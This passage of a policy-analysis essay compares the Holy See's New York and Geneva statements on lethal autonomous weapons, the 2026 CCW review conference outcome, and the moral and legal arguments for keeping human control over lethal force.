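The treaty that the Holy See wants could come from either New York or Geneva, but the 2026 deadline was harder to meet in Geneva. In den Bosch told the consultations that a legally binding instrument went "beyond our present mandate", so the GGE could not have produced one by then unless its members had first agreed to change that mandate.

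The Holy See has some reason to favour Geneva, where it takes part in decisions as a full party. In the General Assembly it cannot vote on whether to open negotiations, although a separate treaty conference could set its own rules on who votes. But a forum without a consensus rule would be more likely to produce the ban the Holy See wants. It has not said publicly how it weighs these considerations, and its statements support, at most, the conclusion that it accepts work in both places.

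### What came of the meeting

Campaigners wanted the consultations to lead to negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called for another meeting in New York and a more ambitious resolution that set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. Amnesty International asked the General Assembly to set up the negotiations itself. The resolution that the Assembly adopted that December neither set that goal nor set up negotiations, and it left the GGE in charge of drafting. Russia had told the First Committee in October that it welcomed the group's "meaningful work" and wanted more countries to join the CCW, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

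The CCW's review conference of November 2026 also did not open treaty negotiations, although nearly 100 countries had backed talks on a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Opposition from big arms producers such as Russia and the United States weakened the conference's agreement, which did not settle whether future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

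These results support the complaint made in New York that consensus lets a few countries hold back a large majority. But the General Assembly might not have done better, since its members had the votes to open negotiations in 2025 and chose not to.

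## How do the New York statements relate to the Holy See's position in Geneva?

The Holy See's missions in New York and Geneva both want a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons and a halt until states have one, and they make the same moral argument for both. The Geneva mission has argued the case for longer and in more detail. It has called for a moratorium on developing and using the weapons since at least 2021. In the First Committee, the Holy See asked states only to "refrain" from developing them, and in 2025 it also asked states to refrain from using them. In November 2026 the Holy See also told the CCW's members which autonomous weapons it most wants to outlaw, which it had not done in its First Committee speeches from 2023 to 2025.

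### Ten years of statements in Geneva

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then head of the Holy See's Geneva mission, spoke about autonomous weapons at a CCW meeting of experts on 13 May 2014. The mission followed this with a 2015 paper on ethical questions and a 2016 paper on the grounds for a ban. The 2015 paper takes up about a dozen pages in a collection of these texts published by the Caritas in Veritate Foundation (2021), a Catholic body in Geneva. The New York mission usually devotes a few sentences to the subject.

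For the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, the Holy See submitted a working paper, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, numbered CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3. Monsignor John Putzer, who was running the mission at the time, presented its position in a speech on 15 December. He asked for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision" of weapons and explained each adjective, as reported by Zengarini, in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*:

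- Adequate supervision preserves ethical principles and ensures compliance with IHL.
- Meaningful supervision keeps the human person as the guide for research, development and use, even where no specific rule applies. Putzer drew this from the Martens clause.
- Consistent supervision means that a weapon can never act against the main purpose or result that a human authority has set for it.

Of the three requirements, only consistency is close to something an engineer could test. A drone sent to destroy a radar station would fail the test if its software could redirect it to a barracks. But a drone that kept to its purpose and mistook a bus for a radar truck might pass, so consistency alone would not protect civilians. The other two are closer to aims, and a government would still have to work out how much supervision achieves them.

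Putzer also called for treaty negotiations, a moratorium on development and use in the meantime, and an international organisation for artificial intelligence, through which all states could share the technology for peaceful purposes. He was disappointed that the GGE had failed the week before to agree on a way forward.

Archbishop Balestrero argued the case to the same group in 2024. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reports that in March he urged the group to give priority to prohibiting and regulating the weapons. In his August speech, *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* (Balestrero, 2024), he called for a "solid legally binding instrument" and an "immediate moratorium". He welcomed the terms "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the chair's draft but asked for "more clarity and common understanding" of them. This is a modest drafting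 request, but it concerns what a person must do to control a weapon, which the First Committee speeches leave open.

In February 2026, Monsignor Daniel Pacho repeated the call for an immediate moratorium at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate Geneva body founded in 1978 to negotiate arms agreements. He complained that diplomacy based on force was replacing dialogue and consensus, and that this had deprived the long-deadlocked conference of its reason to exist (Crux, 2026).

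### A narrower ban in November 2026

The GGE met twice in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September, and adopted its final report at the second session. Press accounts of the Holy See's position that year focus on the paper it then submitted to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference (CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10) rather than on anything its delegates told the group. In the paper, the Holy See starts from the group's report and urges states to turn what they have learned into a concrete framework, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), which draws on a Vatican News summary.

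The Holy See again called for a moratorium on the development and use of LAWS, this time "with a clear and specific prohibition" on weapons that "target human beings" and weapons "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties", as quoted in Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. InfoVaticana interprets this as a moratorium that would last while states negotiated a treaty, which would then ban these two kinds of weapons and regulate the rest. The quoted sentence is less clear, since it attaches the prohibition to the moratorium. But Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) supports InfoVaticana's reading, because it also describes a binding agreement to regulate and control the weapons.

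This proposal is more developed than the one Archbishop Caccia made in New York because it includes regulation, the half of the Secretary-General's recommendation that Caccia left out. If the Italian summary of Archbishop El-Kassis's October speech is accurate, both missions moved toward including regulation in 2026.

The two prohibitions would be hard to apply as worded. An air defence system that fires at incoming missiles would not breach the first, because it does not target human beings. A drone that hunts tanks is a less clear case, because the quoted words leave it uncertain whether the people inside count as targets. The second prohibition could reach much further. IHL permits an attack that is expected to kill some civilians if the loss is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See's wording has no such allowance, and it covers all "human casualties", including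 soldiers. Taken literally, it could ban a missile defence system whose debris might fall on a town. The Holy See probably had unpredictable weapons in mind, but a treaty would need more careful wording.

### What the conference decided

In a post on X on 30 October, ahead of the conference, Pope Leo XIV urged the governments to move towards banning autonomous weapons, according to Silverman (2026) in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. The conference opened on 16 November, and a clear majority of states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen supported doing so within a year, according to Løvold (2026), a supporter of a treaty, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

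By the evening of Thursday 19 November, the operative parts of the proposal were all in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed. Delegates had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". The Holy See's paper is dated the same day. Unless delegates had seen it earlier, it reached them after the argument had moved from what to prohibit to whether to negotiate at all.

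On Friday night the majority gave up the protocol, first for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" and later for simply an instrument. At about two in the morning, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both were gone, and the text committed states to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Løvold also holds the United States responsible, because it had helped Russia weaken the text earlier in the week.

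The Holy See therefore did not get the treaty negotiations it had asked for. Five years after Putzer's speech, the parties to the CCW had agreed to continue working under the same consensus rule.

### Where the missions differ

| Question | New York, 2023–2025 | Geneva, 2021–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A ban on LAWS by 2026 | A binding instrument; in 2026, a ban on two kinds and rules for the rest |
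| Interim measure in the mission's speeches | Do not develop them; from October 2025, do not use them either | A moratorium on development and use |
| Human control | "Adequate human oversight", later "meaningful human control" | Supervision with three requirements (2021); "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" (2026) |
| Legality | "Legally questionable" (2023), then across every legal boundary (2025) | Some systems wholly or partly incompatible with IHL (2024) |

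The Geneva and New York statements differ most clearly on the interim measure. In August 2024 Balestrero asked governments to stop both developing and using autonomous weapons. Two months later, in the First Committee, the Holy See asked governments only to stop developing them.

But the Holy See has also asked for a moratorium in New York. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's Secretary for Relations with States and in effect its foreign minister, did so in September 2023, a few weeks before Caccia asked the First Committee for less, and again in September 2025. The New York and Geneva missions both answer to the department in which Gallagher serves, so they are unlikely to have had different policies. A simpler explanation for the difference is that each First Committee speech reused the previous year's text, as a grammatical error repeated in 2024 suggests.

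The Holy See's wording on human control also carried over between Geneva and New York. Its *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies*, given in New York in April 2024, called for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight", which is Putzer's 2021 formula with one word changed. The immediate source was probably Pope Francis's message for that year's World Day of Peace, which used the same phrase. The wording had changed by 22 May 2025, when the Holy See Mission told the Security Council that decisions over life and death must stay under "meaningful human control", five months before Caccia used that term in the First Committee.

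The Security Council speech also contains the Holy See's simplest description of the treaty, an instrument "prohibiting" LAWS by 2026. Unlike the Secretary-General's phrase, this description does not limit the ban to weapons that work without human control or oversight. The omission may only be for brevity, since many people consider the lack of control part of the definition of LAWS.

The New York mission went further than the Geneva mission on two points. It repeatedly endorsed the 2026 deadline, while Balestrero spoke in August 2024 of "the utmost urgency" without giving a date. In 2025 Caccia condemned the weapons as a class on legal grounds, whereas Balestrero had supported sorting them by how compatible each is with IHL. The Geneva approach is easier to defend to government lawyers, who would ask which rule a given weapon breaks. Caccia's few sentences were too short for that analysis.

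### The moral argument

Both sets of requests rest on a distinction that Pope Francis drew in June 2024, when he spoke about artificial intelligence to leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies. He said that machines make technical choices using algorithms, while people can both choose and decide, and that a decision "demands a practical evaluation". Balestrero quoted this to the GGE, along with Francis's account of an ethical decision as one that considers the likely outcomes of an action as well as the values at stake and the duties that follow from those values.

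A targeting program might estimate how many people a strike would kill and rank it against other strikes. According to Francis, that ranking is a choice but not a decision to kill, because the program has no duties towards the people it counts. Balestrero added that no set of algorithms, however complex, can replicate the human capacity for moral judgement. This claim is about what machines are, so it would also apply to better software.

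According to Merlo, the archbishop told the GGE in March that machines are "objects and not subjects" and cannot "be held accountable for their actions". So if a weapon selects its own victim, no person has decided on that death, and the weapon cannot answer for it. Pacho told the Conference on Disarmament that when autonomous weapons "become" the combatants, moral judgement disappears, "as does the burden of responsibility". The Holy See concludes that the decision to kill must remain with a person. Francis told the G7: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

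Pope Leo has kept the rule and added a concern about reliability. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) released on 25 May 2026, he wrote that nobody may delegate the use of lethal force to "opaque or automated processes", according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026). The November paper's phrase "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" comes from the same sentence. In his post of 30 October, he argued that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. He wrote that machines "are tools, not persons" and that AI must be "disarmed", a call that Constantin (2026) put in her headline, *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI*. A more predictable weapon could address the concern about opacity but would not address Francis's objection.

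The November paper combines the two kinds of reasoning. The Holy See wrote that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to a calculation" because it involves conscience and "recognizing others as people". It also warned that the algorithms of opposing sides might interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them. According to InfoVaticana, the paper does not question whether countries may defend themselves by force, even though a cardinal had said that same week that the pope considers just war theory outdated. Its objection concerns who decides to kill, so a government that believes in armed defence can accept it.

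The premise that no machine could ever make a moral judgement rests on a Catholic understanding of the human person, and some governments will reject it. They could still accept much of the conclusion based on the weaker claim that no one can hold today's machines to account.

### Is it enough that a person is accountable?

A defender of autonomous weapons can argue that a missile that finds its own target after launch is no more a moral agent than a rifle is, and nobody thinks rifles are unlawful for that reason. IHL places duties on people, so the commander who sends the weapon, the officers who approved it and the state that owns it can all be held responsible for what it does. On this view, the Holy See has proved only the undisputed point that the weapon itself is not responsible.

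The Holy See replies by separating moral responsibility from legal liability. In May 2025, the Holy See Mission told the Security Council that human control over life and death is "not only a matter of legal accountability" but "also a moral responsibility". Convicting a commander after a massacre establishes who is legally liable, but it does not show that anyone weighed the victims' lives beforehand, which Francis's idea of an ethical decision requires.

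Another reply, which does not depend on the Holy See's view of the person, is that blame is fair only when whoever is blamed could have foreseen and prevented the harm. A commander who releases a weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea knows roughly what it will hit, but one who releases it over a city for a week does not, and may honestly say that the target the software selected was a surprise. The state could make the commander liable anyway, as some laws make owners liable for dangerous animals. Victims would then have someone to sue, but the person punished might have had no real say in the death.

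The objection is therefore strong against a ban on every weapon that selects a target, but much weaker against a ban on only those weapons whose users cannot predict what they will attack. A person can make the ethical decision before launching a weapon that selects a target, if the limits on place, time and target are tight enough. This supports the two-part treaty in the Geneva paper, and is a reason not to treat Caccia's most sweeping sentences as a guide to the treaty's scope.

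### What if machines obey the law better?

In its 2024 reply to the Secretary-General, Israel argued that autonomy may improve compliance with IHL. Software does not act out of panic or revenge, and a weapon that can identify a tank and abort when a bus appears could spare people whom a frightened soldier would kill. If so, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

Over the years the Holy See has replied in three ways, which are not entirely consistent. In 2014 Tomasi said that autonomous weapons have "a huge deficit which cannot be addressed only by respecting the rules of IHL", as Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014) records. His statement leaves open that a machine could follow the rules, but treats compliance as insufficient.

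In August 2021 the Geneva mission made a practical objection, warning that a swarm of small drones working without direct human supervision might misidentify targets because the software had learned an undetected bias from too few examples. The Catholic Review (2021) quotes the mission's concern about "high risks for civilians" in cities. The objection is a good reason to distrust a manufacturer's claims, but it becomes weaker as testing and training data improve.

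By 2026 the Holy See was arguing that machines cannot comply with IHL at all, because distinction and proportionality demand human virtues that it called "unique and irreplaceable", according to InfoVaticana's Spanish account. Its New York mission had come close to this position in April 2024, when it denied that LAWS could be "morally responsible subjects capable of complying" with IHL. The argument has some force for proportionality because, as Asaro argued in New York, the value of a life is not a number. It is less convincing for distinction, because telling a tank from an ambulance is largely a matter of recognition, which a machine might do well without those virtues.

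Tomasi's reply is the strongest because no improvement in sensors can refute it, but anyone who holds it must be willing to keep people in charge even if a machine would have killed fewer civilians. One can defend that position by arguing that people are owed a human judgement before they are killed. That argument would probably not persuade a government whose first concern is the number of dead.

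Australia has pointed out that IHL contains no express rule requiring human control. If that is right, a weapon is not illegal merely because it lacks such control, and Caccia's claim that LAWS cross "every legal" boundary is too strong. Putzer had already given the Holy See's best answer in 2021, when he used the Martens clause to argue that the human person must guide the use of weapons even "in the absence of specific legal regulations". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself or only helps interpret other rules. Both missions have asked states to write the missing rule into a treaty, and this uncertainty is a reason to do so.
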